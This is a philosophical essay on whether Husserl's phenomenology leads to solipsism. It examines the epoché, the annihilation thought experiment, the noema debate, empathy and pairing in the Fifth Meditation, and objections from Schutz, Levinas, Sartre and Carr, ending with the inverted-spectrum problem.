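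In §54 Husserl asked who the "we" are that constitute the world. The patient, with her name, height and medical history, is one of the things that appear, so the epoché covers her too. Husserl distinguished this human being from what he called the transcendental "I", to whom she and everything else appear. He meant that this "I" appears in the world as that human being, not that there are two people or that the "I" is a part of her soul. Similarly, a map-maker can draw the house she is sitting in. The house is then both on the map and the place from which she draws the map, without contradiction.

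The distinction removes the contradiction, but its bearing on the hard problem is less clear. Marosan reports Robert Sokolowski's comparison with a rook in chess, which can burn or fall off the table as a piece of wood and can checkmate a king as a piece in the game. The comparison explains well why nobody could find checkmate by examining the wood. But if the rook burns, the players can replace it with a bottle top and go on with the same game. If the patient loses the part of her brain that she needs for seeing colours, the colours disappear for her, and describing her as a subject instead of an object does not bring them back.

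Chalmers asks how an object in the world can be a subject, while Husserl's paradox starts from the subject and asks how it can also be an object in the world. Husserl's answer improves on Descartes's because it does not posit two separate things whose connection then needs explaining. But it does not explain why the world stops appearing to a subject when a fraction of a gram of a drug enters one particular body. To that extent, his paradox restates the hard problem with the subject as the starting point.

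## Does suspending belief in the world leave only the self?

Critics have long suspected that when a philosopher suspends belief in the world, only the transcendental "I" to whom the world appears is left. M. C. Dillon, a scholar of Merleau-Ponty, wrote of the "latent solipsism" of Husserl's idealism. But "solipsism" can mean at least four things, and Husserl openly accepted one of them.

### Four kinds of solipsism

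- Metaphysical solipsism: only my mind exists.
- Epistemic solipsism: I can know that my own mind exists, but not that anything else does.
- Methodological solipsism: a philosopher can study mental states without assuming that anything outside them exists.
- Transcendental solipsism: an inquiry into how the world is given has to start from my own experience.

Rudolf Carnap used the term "methodological solipsism" in 1928. In 1975 Hilary Putnam gave it its current meaning, the view that no psychological state presupposes the existence of anything except the person in that state. Husserl used the phrase "transcendental solipsism" in *Cartesian Meditations* for the preliminary stage of his philosophy.

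Metaphysical solipsism, the claim that only my mind exists, is the strongest of the four. If it is true, I cannot know that anything else exists, because nobody can know something false. My mental states would also depend on nothing outside them, and any inquiry would have to start from my mind.

None of the other claims entails metaphysical solipsism. There may be minds I cannot know about, so epistemic solipsism could be true even if I am not alone. A psychologist can study a boy's fear of ghosts without asking whether ghosts exist, and can do the same for everyone in his class, so methodological solipsism is compatible with any number of minds. Methodological solipsism does help a sceptic, who can ask how I know there is a world if my experiences could be the same without one. But the sceptic also needs the premise that I know only what my experiences guarantee.

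Transcendental solipsism entails none of the other forms of solipsism. Someone who starts from her own experience can still learn about things outside it, just as a surveyor has to start measuring from where she is standing but can still learn about the next valley. She may even discover that she cannot describe her experience without mentioning things outside it, in which case methodological solipsism is false.

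The epoché also doesn't imply any doubt about other minds. Hutcheson (2008), in *Husserl's Phenomenological Standpoint*, compares Husserl with a philosopher who criticises creationists' arguments for equal time but leaves the question of evolution to biologists, though she may be quite sure that evolution happened. On Hutcheson's reading, Husserl likewise took no stand on whether other minds exist, though he did not doubt that they do. If so, the epoché suspends the solipsist's denial of other minds as well as everyone else's belief in them. Critics who accuse Husserl of metaphysical solipsism therefore need evidence beyond the epoché, and they usually turn to §49 of *Ideas I*.

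### The annihilation of the world

In §49 Husserl imagined the world ceasing to exist. Someone who finds a blank face on a die can normally explain it, for instance as a misprint, and her other experiences still fit together. Husserl supposed that such explanations stop working. She turns the die back and finds no face at all, reaches for it and touches something soft, and nothing she does afterwards makes sense of this. She might still make out brief, thing-like shapes, but nothing that lasts whether or not anyone perceives it. If all experience became permanently like this, Husserl thought, "there might no longer be any world".

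Consciousness would change greatly in such a case, but he held that its existence "would not be touched". He concluded, in Latin close to Descartes's definition of a substance, that consciousness needs no thing in order to exist. He held that the world exists only *for* consciousness, and "beyond that it is nothing", in the English version that Junqueira reprints. In another text, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he denied that the world could be "independent of an actually existing consciousness".

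Together, these statements make a strong case against Husserl. The world depends on consciousness, which could exist without it. The epoché covers other people too, so the consciousness I start from is my own. Other people are part of the world, so they exist only for my consciousness, while I could exist without them. This comes close to saying that nobody else exists in the way I do. The main claim of §49 was also deliberate. Zahavi (2010), in *Husserl and the 'absolute'*, acknowledges that Husserl repeated it in several texts of 1913–15 and called consciousness the root of every other form of being.

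The argument goes wrong when it moves from consciousness to *my* consciousness. Husserl wrote that the end of the world would mean a loss of order "in each stream of mental processes", and he had good reason to include everyone. A woman with a high fever may see the walls crawl and the floor melt, but this does not destroy the walls, since the nurse beside her sees them standing still. The world would end only if the chaos spread to every possible observer, so the thought experiment does not show that the world depends on any one person. A critic can fairly reply that the nurse, too, must first appear to the woman, but this concerns how the woman knows of the nurse, not whether the nurse exists only for her.

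A consciousness that survived the end of the world would also hardly be a self. Poellner points out that Husserl, a few pages later, described such a consciousness as "soul-less" and "non-personal". Poellner takes this to suggest that it could not form a concept of anything, including itself. If so, it could not wonder whether it was alone. Poellner also thinks Husserl was not entitled to call consciousness "absolute being" at this stage, because he had promised to suspend all claims about what ultimately exists.

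Husserl then asked the opposite question, whether the world could still fail to exist if experience, including what people learn from one another, stayed orderly without end and lacked nothing that the appearance of a single world requires. He thought the suggestion was nonsense. Zahavi stresses that for this reason §49 is not the sceptic's dream, in which everything looks the same although nothing is there. Husserl claimed only that some form of consciousness might exist without a world, not that ours could go on unchanged.

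As Poellner explains, Husserl's view allows that everything a person has ever seen might turn out to be part of an elaborate simulation, but on that view the supposition makes sense only if the person could in principle wake up and see the machine. A realist will answer that we could be mistaken even if nobody could ever discover it. Husserl did not refute this answer, because he relied on a view of truth that the realist rejects, on which we cannot separate what is real from what experience could confirm.

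Husserl later revised §49 in his own copies of the book. Beside the sentence stating that the world is nothing beyond its being for consciousness, he noted that, more precisely, the thought of its being anything more is "countersensical". The note changes a claim about what exists into one about what we can intelligibly suppose. According to Zahavi, Husserl also argued in a text of about 1914–15 that a subject can constitute a world only if it has a body in that world and is related to an open-ended number of other subjects. This is compatible with §49, since the consciousness that survives there would no longer constitute a world. But it means that anyone who does experience a world is not the isolated mind that critics find in that section.

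### Three readings of Husserl's idealism

Scholars still disagree about what Husserl meant when he said that the world exists only for consciousness. Ingarden and later Herman Philipse proposed a reductive reading, that he derived all being from consciousness. A. D. Smith argued in 2003 for a related view, that physical facts are nothing over and above facts about experience, much as a newspaper photograph is nothing over and above its dots.

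In lectures of 1922–23 Husserl rejected any idealism on which nature is a mere illusion. He argued that many experiences can have the same object without having any part in common. Someone may see a die at noon and remember it in the evening. The seeing is over by then and shares no part with the remembering, but both are experiences of the same die. The die is therefore not part of either experience. This argument defeats the crude view that things are bits of the mind, but it does not defeat Smith, who can say that the die is a pattern running through all the experiences anyone could have of it.

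Zahavi objects that if Smith were right, a sufficiently thorough scientist would find consciousness in a stone, but she actually finds atoms and molecules. This objection is not convincing, because the value of a coin depends on what people do with it, yet no chemist finds their habits in the metal. Husserl's insistence that a material thing is not an experience is a better reason to reject the reductive reading.

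Even a reductive idealist need not be a solipsist. Berkeley thought that bodies were collections of ideas, but he believed in many minds and in God. Idealism leads to metaphysical solipsism only if one adds that there is only one mind, and Husserl never said this.

David Carr, Steven Crowell and Amie Thomasson avoid the problem. They hold that for Husserl consciousness constitutes only the *meaning* of the world, not its being. Similarly, a lexicographer who defines the word "planet" does not claim that planets exist or that they depend on her dictionary. A passage of the *Crisis* quoted by Hutcheson strongly supports this reading. Husserl wrote there that no claim about objective being enters phenomenology, "whether as a premise or as a conclusion".

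But the remark about "an actually existing consciousness" is hard to read as being about meanings. Husserl also said that phenomenology includes all metaphysical questions, so far as they make sense. Zahavi concludes that Husserl was not neutral about metaphysics, because he rejected *metaphysical realism* outright. This is the view that reality is what it is independently of any thought or experience, and that we know it truly only when we remove every trace of ourselves from our description.

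Zahavi proposes that Husserl took mind and world to belong together. Husserl told his students in the same lectures that there is no object without a subject and no subject without an object. On this reading, consciousness is necessary for a world but does not produce one, just as air is necessary for a fire but does not start it. Zahavi also reads the word "absolute" modestly, to mean that consciousness appears to itself, which does not make it the source of everything else. The woman's seeing of the die is present to her simply because she is having it, whereas the die can appear only to someone else.

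This reading makes the best sense of Husserl's descriptions of perception and the lifeworld, but it does not fit §49, where he describes the world as depending on consciousness but not the reverse. Zahavi grants that no interpretation fits everything Husserl wrote on the subject, and that Husserl emphasised mutual dependence more in later years.

Zahavi also accepts that, for Husserl, nothing would exist without consciousness. Husserl could still say that the earth existed before there was life on it, because he required only an actual subject who is able to know the object, not one who was there at the time. A geologist who can date the earth's oldest rocks would be enough. But Husserl would have to say that a universe in which nobody was ever conscious makes no sense, and most people seem able to conceive of one. This is a serious objection to his idealism. That idealism does not make him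 a solipsist, though, because the subject who knows the object can be anyone.

### A hallucinated tree

Hubert Dreyfus and Ronald McIntyre accuse Husserl of methodological solipsism, based on Føllesdal's interpretation of the noema as an abstract meaning. Suppose a woman sees an apple tree in blossom. That evening her neighbour cuts it down. The next morning she has a fever and hallucinates the tree exactly as it was.

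On Føllesdal's reading, both experiences have the same kind of noema, a sense such as "apple tree in blossom, seen from this side". A tree fits this sense on the first day, but nothing does on the second. Since the sense is present on both days, this explains how she can have an experience of a tree when there is no tree. Husserl seems to support this reading in *Ideas I*, where he wrote that a tree can burn up but the sense of a perception of it cannot. If the noema directs the experience regardless of what is in the garden, the phenomenologist never has to examine anything outside the experience. Dreyfus thought that this cut the mind off from the world, and recommended Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty instead.

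However, an abstract sense cannot easily pick out one particular tree. Zahavi (2004), in *Husserl’s noema and the internalism-externalism debate*, gives the example of a can of soup that is swapped for an identical one while the viewer's eyes are shut. She then sees a different can, though it fits the same description. Likewise, if the neighbour had replaced the tree with a perfect double, the woman would have seen the double. McIntyre granted that Husserl knew this. Husserl held that the word "this" points to a particular thing without describing it. But McIntyre thought Husserl could not use the point, because which thing "this" picks out depends on the speaker's surroundings, which the epoché excludes.

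Sokolowski and Drummond hold that the noema on the first day is the tree itself, considered just as she sees it from the window. They have to explain why the tree can burn and the noema cannot, since one thing cannot both have and lack the same property. They can answer that long after the tree has become firewood, she may remember it as she saw it. The tree "as she saw it in May" will always be in blossom, but it is not a second tree.

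Husserl's own statements do not settle the dispute. Zahavi quotes a manuscript, probably from 1922, in which Husserl called it "false" to say that consciousness relates to an object *through* a noematic sense. Husserl added that he would be surprised to find such wording in *Ideas I*, but he had written there that each noema refers to its object through its sense.

The second day is the difficult one for Sokolowski and Drummond, because there is no tree to consider in any way. They do not want to say that she sees a peculiar mental tree. According to Zahavi, Husserl thought that a hallucinated object exists neither inside nor outside the mind, but that the experience is still directed at an ordinary thing in the garden that happens not to exist. This rules out the mental tree but leaves open what the noema is. Shim argues against Føllesdal that we perceive the noema of a perception, such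 as the front of a house. This view has a similar problem, because on the second day there is no front of a tree for her to perceive.

Zahavi concedes that Sokolowski and Drummond need to say more about such cases, but suggests that the puzzle arises from considering the hallucination in isolation. If the woman goes outside and reaches for a branch, her hand meets nothing, and if she asks her neighbour, he tells her that the tree is gone. The two mornings do differ once one includes what follows. But she might faint before reaching the door, and then nothing that happens to her would distinguish the hallucination from a brief look at a real tree. Bower (2020) reports in *Husserl on Hallucination* that commentators disagree about whether Husserl took perception and hallucination to be fundamentally the same, and defends the view that he did.

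Føllesdal's reading is therefore stronger for a single brief hallucination. But methodological solipsism requires that all our experiences could occur without any world, and this does not follow from the claim that any one experience of a tree could occur without the tree. Similarly, either player can lose a game of chess, but it does not follow that both can lose the same game.

Section 49 counts against Dreyfus and McIntyre, though they could appeal to it. Zahavi says that people who call Husserl a methodological solipsist almost always cite this passage. In it, Husserl imagines the order of experience breaking down, leaving a consciousness in which nothing holds together for long. The woman who hallucinates seems to see a tree with a far side, rooted in a garden she knows, and she expects its branches to move in the wind. These expectations belong to the order that Husserl imagined breaking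 down. So although some kind of consciousness could survive the loss of the world, the experience of seeming to see this tree could not.

Husserl came closest to methodological solipsism before he introduced the epoché. In *Logical Investigations* he wrote that an experience is the same whether or not its object exists, and he left the question of whether the external world exists to metaphysics. Zahavi notes that by 1906–07 Husserl thought this approach too narrow, because it could not explain how knowledge relates to what really exists.

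Poellner goes further, arguing that Husserl's account of perception commits him to a form of *externalism*, on which some thoughts are available only to someone who lives among real things. When the woman thinks "this is in blossom" on the first day, the tree she sees is part of what she thinks. On the second day there is no tree for "this" to pick out, so she does not have the thought she believes she has. This view explains the swapped tree better than an abstract sense does, and it still allows her to be mistaken. But Husserl must then accept that she can be wrong about what she is thinking, as well as about what is in the garden.

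### What still depends on other people

Husserl can reject some forms of solipsism without showing how one person experiences another. One is the version of metaphysical solipsism on which trees and dice are parts of my mind. If Poellner is right about perception, methodological solipsism is false too, though Føllesdal reads Husserl as accepting it. Transcendental solipsism remains, but only as a rule about where to begin.

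None of this shows that other minds exist, or that anyone can know they do. Hutcheson argues that Husserl could at least show that epistemic solipsism about other minds is unfounded, without proving it false. Experience sometimes gives us a reason to doubt whether a particular figure has a mind, as in a waxworks, but it gives us no reason to doubt this of everyone at once. A sceptic would reply that she needs no reason from experience. If I know that my neighbour has a mind, it follows that mine is not the only mind, and she asks how I could know that. Hutcheson thinks Husserl would answer that the sceptic's scenario shows only that the existence of other minds is not absolutely certain. That is a good answer if knowledge does not require certainty, but it assumes that I have some experience of my neighbour as another subject.

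Husserl's case against scepticism about things also relies on other people. The fever does not undermine belief in the walls, because the nurse sees them standing still, and the woman learns from her neighbour that the tree is gone. If the neighbour were only one more appearance to her, she would gain little by asking him, like the man in Wittgenstein's example who buys several copies of the same morning paper to check its reports.

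## Can another person be more than an appearance to me?

The woman who has lost her apple tree can learn something from her neighbour only if he is more than an appearance to her. At the start of the Fifth Meditation in *Cartesian Meditations* (§42), Husserl asked whether his own method rules this out. If I describe everything purely as it appears to me, do I not become *solus ipse*, a self on its own? A tree may be a unity of all the ways it could appear to me, but other people are, "according to their sense, precisely others". A realist would conclude that phenomenologists have only their own ideas and still need a way to reach the world beyond those ideas.

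Husserl thought that conclusion was premature, because people do experience others and nobody had properly described how. When the woman looks over the fence, she sees her neighbour stacking the logs that used to be the tree. She experiences him as a body among other bodies, but also as moving that body himself and as seeing the fence, the logs and her. Husserl wanted to find out how someone can appear to her in all these ways, and he called such experience *empathy*. He did not mean sympathy, since she experiences her neighbour as another subject even if she cannot stand him.

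### The sphere of ownness

The woman has to leave other people out of her description before she can see what they contribute to her experience. In §44 Husserl asks the philosopher to disregard everything in the world that refers to other subjects, and calls what remains the *sphere of ownness*. The neighbour becomes a moving body. The book on her windowsill is no longer something that somebody wrote, and the fence no longer marks where the neighbour's garden begins. Even the logs change, because she ordinarily takes them to be there for anyone who looks. They are still solid, coloured shapes that stay the same as she moves about, but now only as things that she herself sees or could see.

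In the sphere of ownness, the world loses its sense of being "experienceable by everyone". Husserl held that imagining everyone else dead would not remove this sense. His example is a plague that leaves one survivor. She would still walk past houses that people had built and benches on which anyone could have sat. Physicists also abstract from minds and culture, but they too keep this sense, because they describe a nature that is the same for all observers.

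Nobody lives in the sphere of ownness. We isolate it in thought, much as we can attend to the rhythm of a song and ignore its pitches. Husserl wrote that he was not describing a development in time, so he did not mean that babies begin alone and later discover their mothers. According to Zahavi's *The Later Husserl*, he sometimes called the relation between mother and child the most original of all, and thought that it came before the experience of physical objects. But he also thought that someone could have this layer of experience without experiencing others, though nobody could experience others without it. The comparison with a song does not support that stronger claim.

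Husserl called the exclusion of others a further kind of epoché. Hutcheson (1982), in *Husserl's Fifth Meditation*, argues that this exclusion is only a choice of topic. Husserl says that the woman's experience of others goes on "wholly unaffected", so she just doesn't discuss what it adds to her world. Hutcheson seems right. In a later note Husserl called his wording misleading and explained that he was asking how a self comes to distinguish itself from others.

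### One hand touching the other

The woman's own body stands out in the sphere of ownness. She sees both the logs and her hands, but she feels warmth, cold and touch only in her own body. It is also the only thing she can move directly, whereas she has to use her hands to move a log. Husserl describes it as the only object in which she can "rule and govern" immediately.

When a person touches one of her hands with the other, she also feels the touch in the hand being touched. She therefore knows from her own case that something she can see and touch from outside can also be a body that someone feels from within. According to Zahavi, this experience anticipates both how she would experience another person and how another person would experience her. Someone who knew her own body only from within would have no such model for connecting what a person feels with what others can see.

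If she shakes her neighbour's hand, she again feels one hand touching another, but only from one side. She feels that his hand is rough and that he is squeezing hers, but not how her hand feels to him.

### Pairing

The woman does not feel her neighbour's hand from within, so something else must lead her to take it as a living one. Husserl's answer is *pairing*, a kind of association in which two similar things form a pair before anyone has compared them, and each takes on some of the sense of the other. He gave the example of a child who has just understood what scissors are for. From then on the child sees scissors as scissors at first glance, without recalling the earlier scissors and reasoning from them. Husserl held that the woman likewise sees her neighbour's body as living as soon as she sees him, without inferring this from its resemblance to her own.

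The woman pairs her neighbour's body with her own, which is always present, whereas the child's first scissors may be back in the drawer. More importantly, the child can pick up the new scissors and cut with them, but the woman can never move her neighbour's arm as she moves her own, or feel the splinter in his thumb. Husserl used this difference to explain why she takes his body to be someone else's and not a second body of hers.

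She also takes him to see the woodpile from where he is standing, as she would, in Husserl's words, "if I were there". She cannot be at the woodpile and on her side of the fence at the same time, so Husserl concluded that the self she takes to be at the woodpile must be other than her own. But if a scarecrow stood beside the woodpile, she could have seen the logs from that place too, and she would not take the scarecrow to see them. The argument shows only that *if* someone has the view from the woodpile, it is not her. Before she takes anyone to have that view, the body there must resemble hers and behave like a living one.

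### Why she cannot feel his pain

A woman sees her neighbour drop a log on his foot, and she sees that he is in pain. Husserl called this *appresentation*, the awareness of something as present along with what we strictly perceive. When she sees the near end of a log, she also appresents the far end. She can walk round to look at the far end, but nothing she does will let her feel his pain.

Husserl argued that if another person's experiences were directly accessible to me, they would be part of me, and "he himself and I myself would be the same". He therefore did not regard the woman's lack of direct access to her neighbour's experiences as a defect in her own. Suppose surgeons connected her nerves to his, so that her foot hurt whenever he hurt his. Her pain would be very like his, but it would still be her own, and she would still depend on his face or his word to learn how his foot felt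 to him. Her lack of direct access is therefore part of what makes him another person. Zahavi adds that she experiences him *as* someone who eludes her in this way, so she is not simply missing something.

Hutcheson asks whether Husserl has confused having an experience with being aware of one. If the woman had her neighbour's pain, it would be hers, but it is less obvious that she would have to have his pain to be aware of it. Hutcheson defends Husserl by specifying the kind of awareness. While she looks at the logs, she is continuously aware of her own looking without having to reflect on it, and only the person who has an experience can be aware of it in that way. She can still be aware of his pain in another way, by seeing him wince. Husserl agreed that she can, writing that what I see is not a sign or an analogue, but that "on the contrary, it is someone else".

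### Confirmation by behaviour

She cannot check whether the neighbour is in pain by observing the pain itself. According to Husserl, only behaviour that keeps changing but stays coherent confirms that another's body is a living one. The neighbour hops, sits down on the chopping block, pulls off his boot and is short with her when she asks how he is. Each action leads her to expect others, and what he does next confirms or upsets these expectations. If he starts limping on the wrong foot, she will suspect him of faking the pain for sympathy. If he goes on stacking at the same pace with his boot crushed flat, she may wonder whether he is alive. In such cases, Husserl wrote, we come to experience the body as a "pseudo-organism", as visitors to a waxworks do when they notice that a figure is not breathing.

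Husserl thought that a person first understands another's limbs in use, such as hands that push and feet that walk. She then understands the other's moods, such as anger and cheerfulness, which she knows from how she herself behaves in similar circumstances. Understanding someone else can also teach her about herself, as when she watches her neighbour sulk and realises for the first time that she sulks too.

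Husserl compared this with memory. She cannot bring back yesterday to check what she remembers, so she confirms one memory by others that agree with it. Yesterday is still more than her remembering it. The comparison shows that something can be real for us even though we can never have it before us in the original. It does not show that the two cases are equally secure, because she was present at yesterday's events but has never had her neighbour's pain. A well-made robot might also behave coherently, and Husserl's description of how people in fact confirm that someone is alive and in pain does not rule out a deception that nobody ever discovers.

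### Things that are not only mine

In the sphere of ownness, a log was only the unity of everything the woman sees or could see of it. If her neighbour sees it too, it is more than that. Husserl held that the first thing they share is the neighbour's body, since the body she sees over there is the one he experiences as "here". To experience him at all, she has to take the body she sees as the one he lives in, so Husserl rejected the picture of two private worlds that somebody then has to match. Since the neighbour sees the logs from where his body stands, the logs belong to a single nature that each of them sees from a different place.

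Their experiences need not agree completely. If the neighbour were blind, he could not see that the logs are brown, but he could still feel and stack them. Husserl treated blindness and deafness as departures from a shared normal experience, and held that they never affect every layer of the world at once.

For Husserl, then, a thing is objective if it is there for everyone. Zahavi reports that Husserl also traced the idea of a mere appearance to our experience of other people, so that only someone who has experienced others can call something merely the way it looks to her. This goes too far for ordinary illusions, since a person who had always been alone could discover by touch that a stick in water is straight and call the bend an appearance. But she would be correcting one of her own experiences by another. She does seem to need the idea of someone else to think that all her experience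 together is only one person's view of things.

Husserl denied that the benches would become private when the plague killed the last other person, which might seem to conflict with the idea that things are objective because others can perceive them. Zahavi responds by distinguishing a person's first experience of someone else, which gives her the idea of a thing that is there for everyone, from all her later ones. When Zahavi is alone at his computer, he takes it to be something that others could see, and experiencing somebody else seeing it fulfils that expectation. The survivor still has the expectation, though nothing will ever fulfil it. This explains her case well because she grew up among people, but it does not cover someone who has never met anyone and yet seems to see rocks and trees that do not depend on her.

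### Does my body resemble yours?

The Austrian-born social theorist Alfred Schutz took up Husserl's idea of the lifeworld but rejected the theory of the Fifth Meditation. Schutz (1957), in *The Problem of Transcendental Intersubjectivity in Husserl*, a lecture at Royaumont in France, objected that pairing needs a resemblance that isn't there. The woman sees her neighbour's body from outside, including his face and, when he turns, his back. She sees only parts of her own body, and knows it mainly by feeling its position and movements. Her body as she feels it could hardly be less like his body as she sees it. Vital Ayala (2024), in *Alfred Schutz's Critique of Husserlian Intersubjectivity*, defends Husserl, and lists as Schutz's first objection that Husserl did not sufficiently explain how one gets from one's own body to another person.

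Husserl partly foresaw the problem. He admitted that a body "there" does not pair directly with mine as it appears "here", and said that the other body reminds me of how mine would look if I were over there. But the woman would then have to know how she looks from a distance, and most people can read a smile without thinking of what their own looks like. Husserl's account works better for hands. She sees her own hands grip a log while she feels them do it, and her neighbour's hands look much the same when they grip one. Schutz's objection therefore shows that pairing is an incomplete account, particularly of faces, but not that she could recognise a living body if she had never had one.

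Schutz concluded that intersubjectivity is "a datum of the life-world" and that philosophers should not try to explain how consciousness constitutes it. This has some appeal, since a market trader never has to establish that her customers exist. But we can accept that people share a world and still ask how they experience it as shared. Zahavi points out that Husserl's wider theory would still hold even if his account of empathy failed. The logs can be objective because other people can perceive them, however we come to perceive those people.

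### Is the other a copy of me?

Other critics complained that Husserl made the other person too much like me. If the neighbour gets his sense as a subject from the woman, he may seem to be only the woman herself, moved to the woodpile. Husserl invited this complaint by calling the other a "modification" of myself. The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who had helped translate *Cartesian Meditations* into French, thought this account reduces what is other to what is the same. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961) he argued that each stage of Husserl's analysis tacitly relies on the relation to another person that it claims to build up. On Levinas's view, we meet the other as someone who speaks to us and makes demands on us. The neighbour can contradict the woman or ask for help with his foot, which no version of herself could do.

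In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre described someone who is spying through a keyhole, hears footsteps and is suddenly ashamed. He experiences *himself* as seen, without lending his own consciousness to the person in the corridor. Hutcheson uses another of Sartre's examples, a man on a park bench. To see him as a man rather than a thing is to see the surroundings as arranged around him, and to take him as someone who could look back. Hutcheson finds no transfer from his own case in such experiences. When he steps out of a lift and sees Smith walking towards him, he simply sees Smith, and he brings himself into the description only when he reflects afterwards.

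Hutcheson blames a hidden premise, that we can appresent something only if we have directly experienced something of the same kind. He thinks this is false because we identify people by their bodies, movements and voices, not by consulting our own consciousness. This is a persuasive account of how he recognises Smith. But a child does not notice any transfer when she recognises a pair of scissors either, and a voice helps someone recognise a person only if she already has some understanding of what a person is. It is hard to see how a being without experiences could have that understanding. Husserl's claim that we understand others partly through our own experience therefore still stands, though there is little evidence that a transfer happens every time we see someone.

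The charge that the other is a copy of me is less convincing. Husserl denied that I take the other to be a duplicate of myself, since the other sees things from a different position. He also denied that I could create other subjects, writing, "I can only find them". Zahavi adds that "other" is a relational word, since nobody is other in relation to himself.

Husserl also partly anticipated Sartre. In §56 he observed that the other finds my body in his field of perception just as I find his in mine, so I learn that I am an "other" for him. Sartre treated being seen as more basic than Husserl did, and shame supports his view, since the person at the keyhole may feel ashamed before seeing anybody. Levinas is right that an account of how the neighbour appears does not explain why the woman ought to help him, but the neighbour could not ask anything of her if he did not appear to her at all.

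### Carr's paradox

David Carr found a paradox in the step from other people to objective things. He distinguished a weak and a strong sense in which a thing can exceed my consciousness. In the weak sense, a log exceeds what the woman actually sees of it, because she could also see it from elsewhere. In the strong sense, it exceeds everything she *could* see, because someone else could see the far end while she sees only the near end. Only other subjects can account for the strong sense. But on Carr's reading, Husserl describes the other subject as exceeding my consciousness only weakly, so the neighbour makes it possible for everything else to exceed the woman's possible experience without exceeding it himself.

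Hutcheson argues that this cannot work. If the neighbour's seeing the far end were one of the woman's own possible experiences, she could see the far end while she is not seeing it. And if she died, all her possible experiences would end, but the logs could still be there for him. The neighbour must therefore exceed her consciousness in the strong sense from the beginning. Hutcheson concludes that Husserl put his problems in the wrong order, because the idea of another subject is more basic than he allowed.

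Husserl's account of appresentation offers some defence. It implies that the neighbour's experiences can never become hers, so they do exceed her possible experience, contrary to Carr's description. But the sphere of ownness contains nothing that exceeds her possible experience, so Husserl still has to explain how she could get the idea of such a thing from within it. If she already has the idea, his analysis presupposes what it was supposed to explain.

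### Did Husserl try to prove that others exist?

Whether this circle is a problem depends on what the Fifth Meditation is for. Hutcheson (1981), in *Solipsistic and Intersubjective Phenomenology*, argues that it contains no proof that others exist and was never meant to, because the epoché leaves that question open. Near the end, Husserl says that his theory could only be an "explication of the sense, 'others'". Hutcheson takes this to mean an account of what we count as sufficient reason for believing in other people. Complaining that it proves nothing is like complaining that a philosopher who analyses religious language has not proved that God exists. *The Problem of Intersubjectivity* also questions whether the text can support such a proof, and traces sociologists' habit of reading it as a failed proof to Schutz and Jürgen Habermas.

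A clarification may use the idea it clarifies. A philosopher of science can explain what makes a claim testable and still expect others to test her explanation. In Hutcheson's view, Husserl needed the idea of other subjects from the start, because he presented his descriptions as true, and any rational subject could recognise a truth. He could rely on an everyday understanding of other people and try to clarify it. This answers the objection that his account is circular, but it means Husserl can no longer claim to have derived the idea of others from a layer of experience that does not contain it.

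Some of Husserl's statements go further than Hutcheson's reading. In §62 he declared that "the illusion of a solipsism is dissolved", and he said that others whom experience keeps confirming "do indeed exist". Given his view of truth, he probably thought that describing this confirmation was all anyone could do. A sceptic who thinks that someone might pass every possible test and still have no mind will disagree. Husserl answers the critics who said that phenomenology had no room for other people, but he does not show the sceptic that other minds exist.

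### Possible perceivers

Zahavi finds a reference to others much earlier, in perception itself. When the woman sees the front of a chair, she takes it to have a back now, which only somebody else could see at that moment. Zahavi concludes that her perception refers to possible other perceivers, even if she has never met any or none exist. Husserl called this *open intersubjectivity*. In one manuscript he asked whether empathy merely reveals a community between subjects that is already there, and he answered that it does. Zahavi (2020), in *Beyond Empathy*, adds that intersubjectivity plays a part in using tools and in emotions, not only when people meet face to face.

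This reading would solve several of Husserl's problems. Someone who had never met anyone could still see rocks as independent of her, and pairing would not have to supply the whole idea of another subject. But the step from the back of a chair to other people is open to doubt. The woman might think of the back only as what she would be seeing now if she had sat down on the other side. For Zahavi's conclusion to follow, she must think that different perceivers could *see* the front and back at the same time, not merely that both sides exist at the same time. That is plausible for people who have lived with others, but less clear for someone who has always been alone.

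The possibility of other perceivers also does not show that any exist. Zahavi says that Husserl's analysis shows solipsism to be untenable. The analysis does count against a solipsist who finds the idea of another mind senseless, but not against one who says that other minds could have existed and happen not to.

### Philosophical solitude

Section 54 of the *Crisis*, Husserl's last book, seems to contradict Zahavi's reading. Husserl said there that he had been wrong to "jump immediately into transcendental intersubjectivity" and to pass over the *primal I*, the I who carries out the epoché. This I can never lose its "uniqueness and personal indeclinability". To decline a pronoun is to change its form, and Husserl meant that one cannot turn this "I" into one of many. He wrote that the epoché creates "a unique sort of philosophical solitude". A castaway still knows that she belongs to a society,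 but for Husserl's philosopher, society and the difference between "I" and "you" have become things to describe. Schutz suspected that the transcendental I was a *singulare tantum*, the grammarians' term for a noun that has no plural.

Zahavi replies by citing a manuscript in which Husserl explains why "I" has no plural. The neighbour can call himself "I", but he and the woman can each experience only themselves as "I". Similarly, only one place is "here" for her, but it does not follow that there is only one place. Each subject is unique in this sense, and there can be any number of them.

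Zahavi's reply removes the contradiction between the primal I and a plurality of subjects, but Husserl also says in §54 that this I constitutes the others "starting from itself and in itself" and then counts itself among them. This is reasonable as a rule of method, since the woman can describe her neighbour only as she experiences him. Yet in the same section he says that the primal I first constitutes a sphere of its own and then, on that basis, other subjects. If "first" means that her experience has a layer that could exist without any reference to others, the claim conflicts with open intersubjectivity. Husserl did not need that claim, because a philosopher can begin from her own experience even if that experience has always referred to other people.

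## Do qualia lead to solipsism more readily than the lifeworld?

A woman who describes the logs and tomatoes she sees is describing things her neighbour can see too. If she describes her qualia, and they are private in Dennett's sense, nobody else can check what she says. She may also be unable to know what other people's qualia are like, or even whether they have any. This does not commit her to the view that only her mind exists, because she does not have to deny that other people have qualia.

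### The inverted spectrum

Suppose tomatoes look to Ben the way grass looks to Ana, and grass looks to him the way tomatoes look to her. Locke raised this kind of possibility in 1689, using a violet and a marigold as his example. He thought people's ideas of colour were probably much alike, but he did not argue for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes the most popular version today, in which strawberries and ripe tomatoes look to one person the way grass and cucumbers look to another, and vice versa.

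Ben and Ana both learned the word "red" from people pointing at tomatoes and fire engines, so they both call tomatoes red. They also stop at the same traffic lights. But if only red and green were swapped in Ben's experience, his judgments of similarity would reveal it, because an orange would not look similar to a tomato to him. To hide the difference, other colours have to be swapped too. Eight hues can be arranged in a circle: red, orange, yellow, lime, green, turquoise, blue and purple. If yellow and blue stay where they are, while red swaps with green, orange with lime, and purple with turquoise, any two hues are still as many steps apart as before. Ben then sees an orange as Ana sees a lime, and he agrees with her that orange is next to red, because lime is next to green.

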